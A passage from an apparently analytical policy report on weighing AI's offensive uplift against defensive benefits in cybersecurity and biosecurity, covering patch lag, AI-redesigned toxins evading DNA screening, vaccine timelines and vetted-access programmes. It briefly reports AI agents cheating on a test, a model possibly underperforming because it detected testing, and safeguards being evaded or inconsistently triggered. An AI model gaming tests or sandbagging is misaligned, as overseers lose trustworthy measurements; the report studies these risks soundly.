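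Releasing a model's weights openly ends the head start for vetted defenders, but it also gives the model to defenders the developer had left out. A net estimate should therefore have c(t) rise faster after an open release, at least among organisations with the staff to use the model.

### Who stays unprotected

Many organisations have neither the staff nor the incentive to install patches quickly. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge organizations" and argue that their neglect of security has often been reasonable. Skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on lucrative targets, so a small firm with poor security usually escaped attack. Such a firm also doesn't bear the whole cost of a breach, since much of it falls on customers whose data the attackers steal. A British government survey they cite found that only 32% of businesses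 had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

AI undermines this calculation by making each extra attack cheaper. It can search for vulnerable machines, adapt an exploit to each one and sort through the stolen data, all of which used to take skilled labour. Murphy and Stone therefore expect attackers to target firms that previously weren't worth the effort.

Even a large company may be slow to patch. In March 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax learned of a critical flaw in software it used. Its staff patched most of the affected systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers entered through it two months later, stayed for 76 days and took records on about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of the company's systems, but Equifax had not finished either. Murphy and Stone think AI could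 help by keeping such an inventory up to date, though each company would have to adapt the tool to its own mix of systems.

Operators of industrial systems often have to wait for the equipment's maker to supply a fix. In 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, web companies could update quickly. But the makers of industrial control equipment had to add the corrected code to their products, test them and send out new versions. That took weeks, and equipment whose maker had gone out of business never received the fix.

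Volunteers with little money for security reviews maintain some of the code that millions of systems depend on, and some already struggle to keep up with the flaws Anthropic reports to them. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of some flaw-reporting programmes, including curl's, to a similar backlog.

Because these groups are so different, a simple count of protected targets can mislead. The following shares are invented.

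| Type of target | Share of targets | Share of harm at stake | Protected after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal devices that update themselves | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Small firms' servers | 9% | 30% | 40% |
| Hospitals and industrial systems | 1% | 40% | 10% |

85% of targets are protected, but they account for only 43% of the potential harm. An estimate based on the number of protected targets would therefore put the remaining exposure at 15% instead of 57%. It would overstate exposure if the most valuable targets belonged to large technology companies that patch first.

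A head start also increases the slowest groups' share of the remaining harm. Suppose half the potential harm is to targets whose unprotected share halves every three months, and half is to targets whose unprotected share halves every twelve. Without a head start, total harm is 108 units, and the slow half suffers 80% of it. With a six-month head start, the total falls to 67, but the slow half suffers 92% of it. Giving a model early to the most capable defenders helps the people who would have caught up soonest anyway, unless those defenders make software that the others use. Murphy and Stone expect some benefit of this kind, because customers of a large software company gain when it fixes its products.

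All these examples assume that an attacker who meets a protected target gives up. If attackers move on to an unprotected target instead, coverage prevents much less harm. Suppose they can cause the full 10 units a month until only 10% of the harm at stake is unprotected, and then begin to run out of victims. In the fast example, the total without a head start is then about 143 units instead of 43. Some switching between targets is likely because AI helps attackers find vulnerable machines.

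### Will defenders gain the advantage later?

Several experts expect AI to help attackers first and defenders in the long run. The National Academies expect attackers to benefit first because AI can speed up finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and change systems that must keep running. Later, AI could let defenders inspect and repair their systems continuously. Attackers would find that hard to copy because defenders can see far more of their own networks.

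Lohn (2025), whose analysis Murphy and Stone summarise, also expects AI to both help and hurt defenders. AI will probably give them more products to protect, and more complicated ones, and it may speed up the discovery of flaws. But it may also help developers design software with fewer flaws. This benefit will take time, because most of the code in use is old, and Murphy and Stone report that AI is worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

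Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a similar forecast for different reasons in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. He argues that AI is good at recognising patterns, which defenders need to detect intruders, but poor at the deception and creativity that serious attacks require, so attackers have an opportunity only while defenders are slow to adopt AI. His main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The agents carried out 17,600 actions in four days, and Hugging Face, which was using its own AI agents, detected them almost at once.

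That example is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents got in, and they were trying to cheat on a test, so their noisy behaviour is a poor guide to how a criminal would use a model told to stay hidden. The argument also depends on AI's current weaknesses, and models have improved quickly at other parts of an attack. Maschmeyer himself expects small and medium-sized firms to remain attractive targets, and warns that the defensive advantage "will not come by itself".

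These forecasts attribute attackers' early advantage to slow adoption by defenders, which subsidies, staff and simpler rules could speed up. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws offers a different explanation, in which equal growth in both sides' searching helps attackers until each side has found about half of the flaws. If that is the main cause, faster adoption will not be enough, and defenders will also have to search more of the code and repair the flaws they find. Forecasters cannot predict when the advantage will shift to defenders without specifying which cause they rely on.

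The change may also never come for many targets. It requires investment from organisations, which Murphy and Stone observe usually spend more on security only after an attack and then need months or years to modernise. If many are attacked at once, there may not be enough specialists to hire. The workload is growing too. Abbasi reports that instances of known exploited flaws rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before, but the number still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million over the same period. The forecast is also hard to test because, according to the National Academies, there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs offensive or defensive work.

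New models may restart the process before defenders finish. Suppose a better model appears every six months and exposes so many new flaws that every target is unprotected again. In the fast example, if attackers get each model immediately, harm averages about 5.4 units a month and defenders never gain the long-run advantage. If defenders get each model six months before attackers, the average is about 1.4 units. A complete reset is an extreme assumption, since some defences, such as good backups, keep working whatever model the attacker has. But even after a partial reset, defenders need a new head start with each generation of models.

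## Biological defence: detection, screening and countermeasures

Delays in defence do more harm in biology than in software, because a contagious disease keeps spreading until somebody controls it. The three main defences against a biological attack are DNA order screening, biosurveillance and medical countermeasures. Companies that make DNA can screen their customers' orders, which lowers the probability of success (P) by making dangerous material harder to obtain. The other two take effect once an attack has begun, and they lower the harm per success (h). Any of the three could also lower the number of attempts (N) by convincing would-be attackers that they will fail.

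AI can speed up some of this work. But defenders also depend on laboratories, factories and clinics, which need time whatever software they use.

### Detecting an outbreak earlier

Suppose infections double every 5 days. If defenders detect the outbreak 15 days earlier and respond as promptly as before, the response starts three doublings sooner, when there are one eighth as many infections (for example, 1,000 instead of 8,000). The gain depends on how fast the disease spreads.

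| Days gained | Infections when the response starts, if they double every 5 days | If they double every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 87% | 93% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 35% |

The gain from earlier detection lasts only if the response controls the outbreak. If the response makes infections halve every 10 days, later infections are proportional to the number when the response begins, so acting 15 days earlier avoids seven-eighths of them. If the response only slows the spread, so that infections double every 10 days instead of every 5, an outbreak detected early follows the same course as one detected later, but 15 days behind. On any given date it is about 35% as large, but it eventually reaches the same size. The delay can still save lives if a vaccine arrives in the meantime.

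England's first COVID-19 wave in 2020 shows how much acting a week earlier can matter. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* simulates the wave with the government's measures introduced on their actual dates, and again with the same measures introduced one or two weeks earlier.

| When measures began | Modelled deaths by 1 June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Actual date | 46,393 |
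| One week earlier | 11,998 |
| Two weeks earlier | 3,075 |

Each week earlier that the measures start cuts deaths by about three-quarters, as expected if infections were doubling every 3.6 days. The measures did bring infections down, so the advantage of starting earlier would have lasted at least until June. The count stops there, and some people spared in the spring might have caught the virus in a later wave.

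These figures show the value of gaining a week, but not how many days AI saves. AI can search hospital records, laboratory results and genetic sequences from sewage for unusual patterns, and it may notice some that analysts would miss. But it can't shorten the time between infection and symptoms, and somebody still has to collect each sample and take it to a laboratory. If AI cuts the analysis from one day to a few minutes but the samples still arrive once a week, defenders gain about a day. In the first example, that would reduce infections at the start of the response by 13%.

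Officials also have to act on the warning. Suppose an AI system raises the alarm 15 days early, but has raised so many false alarms before that officials wait 10 days for confirmation. They gain 5 days, and infections fall by half instead of by seven-eighths. The Dutch institute that took 19 hours to respond to an intrusion had the same problem.

A fair test would run an AI detector alongside an existing surveillance system and record every alert from each, including false ones, and when officials could have acted on it. Seasonal influenza and other common diseases would provide enough outbreaks for the test. The results would apply best to attacks using a disease that spreads similarly. A toxin does not pass from person to person, so early detection helps mainly by getting treatment to people already exposed.

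### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies screen each order against databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins before filling it. *ADAPT* dates this screening policy to voluntary standards that an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced in 2009. The US government issued guidance a year later, and the UK, New Zealand and the EU have since put forward their own frameworks, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*.

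AI has made this comparison less reliable. DNA carries the instructions for proteins, and some proteins are toxic. AI design tools can propose a protein with a similar structure to a known one but a different sequence. Software that looks for similar sequences may not recognise it. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues noticed the problem while preparing for a workshop in October 2023. They sent redesigned versions of a toxin's sequence to four DNA companies for screening, and nearly all the versions passed (The Tech, 2025).

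A larger group then tested the screening tools more thoroughly and worked with their makers to fix them. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, summarises the results, which *Science* published in October 2025. The researchers used AI to generate roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins.

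| Sequences screened | Result |
|---|---|
| Original proteins, before the patches | The tools flagged nearly all |
| AI-redesigned variants, before the patches | Detection varied by tool, and one missed more than 75% |
| Variants most likely to work, after the patches | The tools flagged 97% on average |

The figure for the weakest tool comes from a news report carried by Event Frontier. The 97% comes from *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give the improvement, because the first is for the worst tool and the second is an average over all the tools. Some tools already did well before the patches, so the average improvement was smaller than the table might suggest.

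The 97% also covers only the variants that computer models judged more likely to keep the original protein's function. Science News instead describes the remaining 3% as a share of all variants. No one knows how many of the variants would be toxic. If most would not be, the gap was less dangerous than the raw detection rates imply, and closing it prevented less harm.

Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that developing the patches and distributing them to DNA companies around the world took 10 months. The project, which Microsoft says began in late 2023, stayed confidential for about two years. Many of the design tools were open source, so defenders had no head start in access to them. Their advantage was knowing about the gap and keeping it secret. The researchers also tried to limit the harm from disclosure when they published. WBHM's *AI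 designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that a non-profit organisation decides who may see the sensitive data and software, an arrangement that Horvitz believes no scientific publication had used before.

The screening tools already caught nearly all the original proteins, so the patches mainly repaired a weakness that AI design had created. The repair can therefore bring net harm on this route back towards zero, but not below it, as with the repair of a software flaw that only users of a model could have found. Screening also lowers P only for attacks that depend on an order from a company that screens.

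AI could improve screening beyond fixing the weaknesses that AI itself creates. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a protein does, regardless of which known sequences it resembles. It would start with toxins, which are easier to assess than the more complicated functions of a pathogen. If the software worked, it could catch hazards that today's databases miss, including some that don't involve AI. It is still a research proposal, so an estimate should not count it as an existing defence.

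Present screening tools may keep working for some time. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the patched tools largely held up in further tests, but they expect the tools to become less effective as protein design improves. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* similarly forecasts that screening will keep the most dangerous agents out of most people's reach for many years, while design tools gradually undermine it. Nobody knows how long a patch's benefit will last, but an estimate that assumes the 97% figure will hold indefinitely will be too optimistic.

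### The four stages of a vaccine timeline

A vaccine or drug has to pass through design, trials, manufacture and distribution. The number of days this table gives for each stage is invented.

| Stage | Days | What AI could do | What it cannot speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | Propose and rank candidates | Laboratory tests of the candidates |
| Trials | 180 | Help choose trial sites and analyse results | The time volunteers take to develop immunity or side effects |
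| Manufacture | 70 | Plan production and spot faults | Building factories and growing or making the ingredients |
| Distribution | 50 | Forecast demand and plan deliveries | Training health workers and installing refrigeration |

In this example, a vaccine takes 330 days, including 30 for design. If AI cuts the design stage by 90%, it saves 27 days, or 8% of the total. Even instant design would leave 300 days. The stages can also overlap. If a government promises to pay for doses whether or not the vaccine works, a company can start making them before the trials finish. That could save up to 70 days, more than twice as many as AI saves.

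There is already some evidence that AI can help with design. An AI system called the Virtual Lab designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against the virus that causes COVID-19, and researchers then tested them in the laboratory. Anterola and colleagues cite this as one sign that AI may also be lowering practical barriers to misuse, so the same experiment could appear on both sides of a net estimate. The evidence of defensive benefit is early, since a protein that works in a laboratory may still fail in people.

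### What the 100 Days Mission could have saved

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat, about a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccine took. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many lives meeting that target would have saved in the last pandemic.

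The researchers used a model of how COVID-19 spread in 180 countries and territories, excluding China, and fitted it to estimates of excess deaths. They then simulated vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after scientists published the virus's genome and 232 days before vaccination actually began. In the main scenario, each country vaccinated at the same pace and kept its restrictions for the same length of time as it did in reality.

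| Scenario | Deaths avoided by the end of 2021, millions |
|---|---|
| Vaccination starts 232 days earlier | 8.33 |
| The same, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems | 11.01 |
| Vaccination starts earlier, and countries lift restrictions over two months once they reach a vaccination target | 5.76 |
| Vaccination starts earlier, and countries reopen schools first and lift other restrictions more slowly | 7.12 |

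The 8.33 million is 57% of all excess deaths over the period. If countries use the earlier vaccine to lift restrictions over two months, it saves almost a third fewer lives, though they also benefit from reopening sooner. Attackers can similarly reduce the benefit of a better defence by adapting to it, but here the reduction comes from defenders relaxing their own precautions.

Barnsley and colleagues estimate the value of faster vaccines, not of AI. They do not model how anyone would reach the 100-day target. Crediting AI with all 8.33 million lives saved would mean assuming that it could shorten every stage, including the trials and the first production runs.

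Saving a small amount of time could still prevent many deaths in a pandemic of this size. Spread evenly over 232 days, 8.33 million deaths come to about 36,000 for each day gained. If AI saved the 27 days in the invented timeline, this average would imply about 970,000 fewer deaths. The true figure could be much higher or lower because deaths rose and fell during the pandemic, and it would be zero if the finished design then had to wait for a factory.

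The estimate warrants caution for two other reasons. Vaccinating more people earlier might have changed how the virus evolved, and Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that variants able to escape immunity could have appeared sooner. CEPI also funded the study, which evaluates its own mission, although the researchers report that they had full freedom in designing it.

Where the lives would have been saved depends heavily on distribution. More than half of the 8.33 million lives were in lower-middle-income countries, where many people had no vaccine when the delta variant arrived in 2021. Better manufacturing and health systems would have saved another 2.68 million lives that faster design alone could not. Barnsley made the same point in a statement from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine.

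Governments can also lose time after a vaccine exists. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimates that vaccination in Brazil saved the lives of more than 58,000 people over 60 in its first seven months, and that an earlier start by the government could have saved another 47,000. Designing the vaccine faster would have done little for those 47,000 if the government had still started late.

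One way to avoid the delay is to make the vaccine before the outbreak. *Quantifying the impact of a broadly protective sarbecovirus vaccine* models a stockpiled vaccine that would work against a whole family of coronaviruses, including ones that have not yet infected people. Its scenarios assume that countries already hold enough for 40%, 60% or 80% of eligible people, or that poor countries have enough for 20% and rich ones for 80%. AI might make such a vaccine easier to design, and there would be years to test it. But somebody would have to buy the doses and replace them as they expired, without knowing whether anyone would ever use them.

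### Why subtraction is harder than in software

Biological attacks are so rare that there are almost none to count, whereas the cybercrime model discussed earlier starts from 80 million phishing attempts a year. WBHM reports that Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. James Diggans, the company's head of policy and biosecurity, thinks the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero".

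That is reassuring about N, but it makes an improvement in screening nearly impossible to observe. If one malicious order arrived every two years and AI raised the detection rate from 97% to 99%, it would stop one more order per century. Few referrals could also mean that screening deters attackers, or that the software misses some orders. Analysts would have to judge the tools by tests like those of Wittmann and colleagues, and then guess how often anyone would put the tools to real use.

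The defences also need physical supplies and public money. Each person vaccinated needs a separate dose, whereas a company can copy a finished software patch to a million computers at almost no cost. Barnsley and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that the world spent $99 billion on vaccinations in 2021, and they add €35 billion for research, development and advance purchases. This spending belongs in C, the separate term for what defenders spend.

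Governments may not fund biological defences. If AI could help produce a vaccine that would prevent 10,000 expected deaths a year from attacks, but there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will pay to make it, the expected benefit is 2,500 deaths prevented a year. The offensive uplift does not depend on funding in the same way. Even cheap defences can stall. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* attributes the lack of international action on screening to the expense of regulation and the complexity of the problem. It proposes free, automated screening, which might persuade governments that don't want to put their own companies at a disadvantage.

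### Benefits against natural outbreaks

Surveillance, vaccines and drugs also protect people from diseases that nobody spreads on purpose, and this may be most of their value. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in one year across 185 countries and territories, based on officially reported deaths. No biological attack in modern times has killed nearly as many people.

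Counting the lives that biological defences save from natural outbreaks can change an estimate from net harm to net benefit. Suppose attacks would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year without AI, 3,000 if only attackers used AI, and 2,400 if defenders used it too. Suppose the same defences also save 5,000 people a year from natural outbreaks.

| What the estimate counts | Change in expected deaths a year |
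|---|---|
| Attacks, gross | +2,000 |
| Attacks, net | +1,400 |
| Attacks and natural outbreaks, net | −3,600 |

Net harm, as defined earlier, is the second row. It includes savings on ordinary cybercrime, but a natural outbreak is not an attack.

A life saved from influenza is worth as much as one saved from an attack, and a government deciding whether to allow a model should consider both. But if an estimate of misuse harm subtracts the influenza deaths that AI helps prevent, it is hard to see why it should not also subtract the cancer deaths that AI may help prevent. It would then cover everything good and bad that AI does. A developer could offset any amount of biological risk with enough medical progress, and readers could no longer tell whether attacks had become more dangerous. It is clearer to report the lives saved from natural outbreaks next to the net figure for attacks.

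Natural outbreaks can still provide evidence about defence against attacks. They happen often enough to show whether AI-assisted surveillance detects outbreaks days earlier, or whether AI-designed drugs pass their trials. This evidence might not fully apply to attacks, because an attacker may choose an agent against which defences are weak, and an average year of natural disease is a poor guide to a rare catastrophe. But it is better than having no measurements of defence.

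### Why Anterola and colleagues set no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their expected-harm method to biology and concluded that there was too little evidence to set a numerical threshold. They kept the same formula but did not assign values to N or h. In cybersecurity, they could check each factor at least roughly against records of attacks. In biology, N for sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed the probability of completing a whole attack, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can judge each of these carefully, but there is no record of past attacks to check their judgements against.

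Tests of AI models do not fill the gap. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covered a whole attack, that experts across the field had validated, and that models had not already mastered. Leading models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts, but answering questions is much easier than carrying out laboratory work.

Trials that compare people with and without AI come closer to what is needed, but their results differ. A 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in how viable people's plans were with and without the language models of that time. In Anthropic's later trials with experts, those using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high, just short of the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged the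 next model, Opus 4.6, to be slightly less helpful. The trials were small and were reported without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may both be noise. A model may also have performed worse because it detected that it was being tested.

Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold would need instead. A panel of experts would estimate how much AI helps with each step that currently holds attackers back, giving a range for each estimate. Analysts would then combine the ranges in many simulated scenarios. The threshold might apply if attackers' chance of success at least doubled even in the 90th-percentile scenario. Anterola and colleagues want the panel to include people who work in biodefence, because they know how well the existing barriers perform. No panel has yet produced these estimates for biology.

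Without a figure for gross harm, we cannot subtract a defensive benefit from it. It may still be possible to learn whether net harm is positive or negative, since that depends only on ratios. If the factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's trial were to carry over to real attacks, and the number of attempts stayed the same, defenders would have to prevent about 49% of the harm to break even (1 − 1/1.97, using the formula given earlier).

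In the modelling of COVID-19, vaccines that arrived 232 days earlier prevented 57% of deaths, which would be enough to offset the estimated harm from AI misuse. At the same average rate, the 27 days that AI saved in the hypothetical timeline would prevent only about 7%, far too little to do so. Neither percentage is a forecast, because a trial of written plans does not measure attacks and a future disease may spread quite differently from COVID-19. But the gap is so wide that, for vaccines at least, whether the net effect is harm or benefit could depend on how many days AI actually saves.

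## Which benefits can be credited to the model that gives the uplift

When defenders use a model to prevent harm, its developer may not be justified in subtracting all of that harm from the harm the model adds. Defenders might have prevented some of the same attacks with narrower access to the model, with another company's model or with no AI at all.

### How the baseline changes the credit

Suppose cyberattacks cause 100 units of expected harm a year if nobody has a new model, 80 if only vetted defenders have it, 95 if anyone can use it through a public API, and 130 if anyone can download its weights. Public API access then causes 5 fewer units of harm than no model and 15 more than restricted access. A developer who cites the 5-unit reduction and a critic who cites the 15-unit increase can agree on all these estimates, because they are comparing public access with different alternatives.

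Now suppose a rival has already released a comparable model to the public.

| What the developer does with its model | Expected harm if no comparable model exists | Expected harm if a rival's model is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it internal | 100 | 95 |
| Gives it to vetted defenders | 80 | 95 |
| Opens it to the public | 95 | 95 |
| Publishes the weights | 130 | 130 |

The developer's public release now changes nothing, because attackers and defenders could already use an equivalent model. It therefore causes neither the 15 units of extra harm nor the 5 units of benefit. A developer who cites the rival's model to excuse the harm can't also take credit for the benefit. Publishing the weights would still add 35 units, because the rival runs its model on its own computers and can refuse requests and close accounts, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

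Companies that release at about the same time can each use the other as an excuse. Suppose two developers have equivalent models and each expects the other to release publicly. Each finds that its own release adds no harm, so both release publicly and harm is 95. If both had restricted access, harm would be 80, but neither company's estimate includes the extra 15 units. Koessler and colleagues warned about this kind of reasoning. Companies do take their competitors into account, and Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI's safety framework makes its risk assessment depend on other developers' behaviour. A government that can set rules for both companies should compare 95 with 80.

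A single developer cannot decide what its rivals do, so its baseline should be the best release condition it could choose, given the models that already exist. Comparing with a world without the model instead tests whether AI has made attacks more harmful overall.

A rival model that hasn't been released yet weakens the case for restriction but doesn't remove it. If the rival goes public after six months, restricted access leads to 87.5 units of harm over the year (half a year at 80 and half at 95), compared with 95 for immediate public release. Restriction therefore avoids 7.5 units, instead of the 15 it would avoid without the rival. It also avoids 7.5 if the rival publishes its weights, because harm then runs at an annual rate of 130 for the second half of the year, whatever the developer did earlier.

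### Where the marginal-risk approach came from

Much of the current debate about baselines began with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging them by marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to a recommendation in an earlier policy brief.

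Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, describes how much of that risk exists without open models, and lists the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, but not that the studies were wrong.

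In the method's fifth step, an analyst may count new defences that open models themselves make possible, such as better tools for testing software. But Kapoor and colleagues say the method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk and doesn't consider what society loses if the developer withholds the weights. An analyst can therefore lower the estimate of cyber risk to account for better software testing, but not for faster scientific research.

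They also warn against assuming that closed models are safe. An analyst who compares open weights with an API should examine how well the API's safeguards work, since users can sometimes evade them.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Since then, developers have preserved that better access partly by restricting their strongest models, so the 2024 finding is a poor argument for lifting those restrictions.

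### Could defenders have the benefit without the uplift?

The main argument against giving a public release full credit for its benefits is that they can be separated from its harms. If vetted defenders can do the protective work, the developer doesn't need to give the model to attackers as well. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) considered other ways to achieve the aims of open release.

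To see how much of the defensive benefit can be credited to the model, suppose that attackers using it raise expected harm by 40%, while vetted defenders using it cut expected harm by 20%.

| Who has the model | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| Attackers only | 140 |
| Vetted defenders only | 80 |
| Vetted defenders and attackers | 112 |
| Everyone | 95 |

With public access, defenders prevent 45 units of harm in total (140 minus 95), slightly more than the 40 that attackers would add. But vetted defenders could have had the model without a public release. Extending access from them to everyone lets attackers add 32 units (112 minus 80) and lets the remaining defenders prevent 17 (112 minus 95). A developer choosing between restricted and public access can therefore credit the public release with only 17 of the 45 units.

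This argument has three premises, each partly true: that a developer can tell defenders from attackers, that the defenders it approves can produce most of the benefit, and that attackers will not soon have something equivalent.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme tries to tell defenders from attackers by checking users' identities. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised penetration testing. GPT-5.5-Cyber is meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable.

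In one example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, to check that a repair works. The ordinary model refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack. The wording of such a request doesn't show whether the user owns the website, so a developer has to rely on identity checks, agreed limits on what the user may test, and monitoring, all of which can fail. Surnow's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview despite the tight restrictions on it.

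Safeguards also stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Some refusals are inconsistent. R&D World reports that Cloudflare's security chief saw Mythos refuse to write an exploit against live infrastructure, then comply after an unrelated change to its environment. Inconsistent safeguards can waste defenders' time and still fail to stop a persistent attacker.

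Vetting leaves out many defenders. Even after its expansion, Project Glasswing consisted mostly of large companies. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses, since they may lack access to the best models or the money and staff to use them. Glasswing's members did disclose far more flaws without a public release of the model. This supports the separability argument for the software they make, but it is little evidence that the argument holds for a small clinic with an unpatched server.

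Organisations can sometimes benefit from a model without having access to it, though. Surnow suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan a customer's network as a service. OpenAI has since adopted a version of this, letting approved security companies build its vetted models into their products in June 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. By August the programme, now part of a wider scheme called Daybreak, included Accenture, IBM, Cisco and Cloudflare. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the approved company keeps control of the model and the customer receives the results.

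Other parts of Daybreak are for defenders who could not pay for such a service. ITPro reports that more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, have agreed to take part in Patch the Planet, which helps projects fix reported flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. Restricted access can also extend to other countries. NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA and agencies in France, Germany and Poland have access to OpenAI's cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.

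These programmes show that vetting can reach well beyond large technology companies, but they don't show how much protection the additional defenders gain. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) a month, but token use doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. In August, OpenAI said that too many defenders still lacked access. In the example, each unit of the 17 that service providers can deliver under restricted access reduces the benefit credited to public release by one unit.

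The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a stronger complaint from some security researchers. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for general defensive work, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If those attackers already have an equivalent model, refusing a defender's request protects nobody. But the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by some months. The complaint therefore justifies giving defenders at least as much help as the best open-weight model would, but does not by itself justify giving everyone the strongest closed model.

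### How far restricted access has to reduce exposure

Anterola and colleagues assign values to the release-condition multipliers introduced earlier. The dollar figures below are their estimate for a model as capable as Mythos, scaled by those multipliers.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Harm AI adds, billion dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2.0 | 135.8 |
| Public API | 1.0 | 67.9 |
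| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 39.3 |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than 0.01 |

They break each multiplier down as

s = (A × C × T × D) + L

where A is the attackers' access, C is how much of the model's capability they can use, T is how many requests they can make, D is the chance that monitoring misses them, and L is leakage. The multiplier for vetted access varies a hundredfold between types of attacker. Low-skilled criminals rarely pass identity checks, so theirs is 0.001. States can pose as legitimate customers, so theirs is 0.09.

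To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of public access (1 ÷ 67.9), or to about 0.74% to keep it below $500 million. Anterola and colleagues offer these as targets for auditors and don't claim that any existing programme meets them.

The multipliers, like most inputs to their model, are their own assumptions. The 1.5% also depends on the $500 billion baseline for cybercrime. Across the baseline's confidence interval, the permitted exposure ranges from about 7% down to 0.7%. It is 0.6% if established criminals also gain from AI, which raised the added harm to about $164 billion in the earlier calculation. The benchmark also does not match the model well, because the Californian law refers to $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the model adds up the damage from mostly small incidents over a year.

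Vetted access passes the test by a factor of three on the central estimates, but a single leak could reverse that result. The multiplier for criminals who attack larger companies is 0.009. If a few ransomware groups used stolen accounts and raised it to 0.05, those attacks alone would add $900 million and the total would exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues are therefore more confident in their verdict on public access than in the one on vetted access.

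All of these figures are based on gross harm, and subtracting even a small defensive benefit changes the target a lot. Suppose vetted defenders use the model to prevent 1% of ordinary cybercrime, or $5 billion a year. The developer could then allow $6 billion of added harm and still keep net harm to $1 billion, so permitted exposure would rise from 1.5% to 8.8%. But those defenders would prevent the same $5 billion under stricter vetting, as long as it didn't exclude or obstruct them, so the saving is a good reason to offer vetted access but doesn't justify careless vetting.

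On the same figures, replacing vetted access with a public release becomes harder to justify as vetted defenders prevent more attacks. If they prevent none, AI-equipped defenders under public access must prevent about 12% of all cybercrime, including the attacks AI adds, for the release to do better. If vetted defenders already prevent 10%, the share under public access must be about 21%.

### Astra and the mixed release

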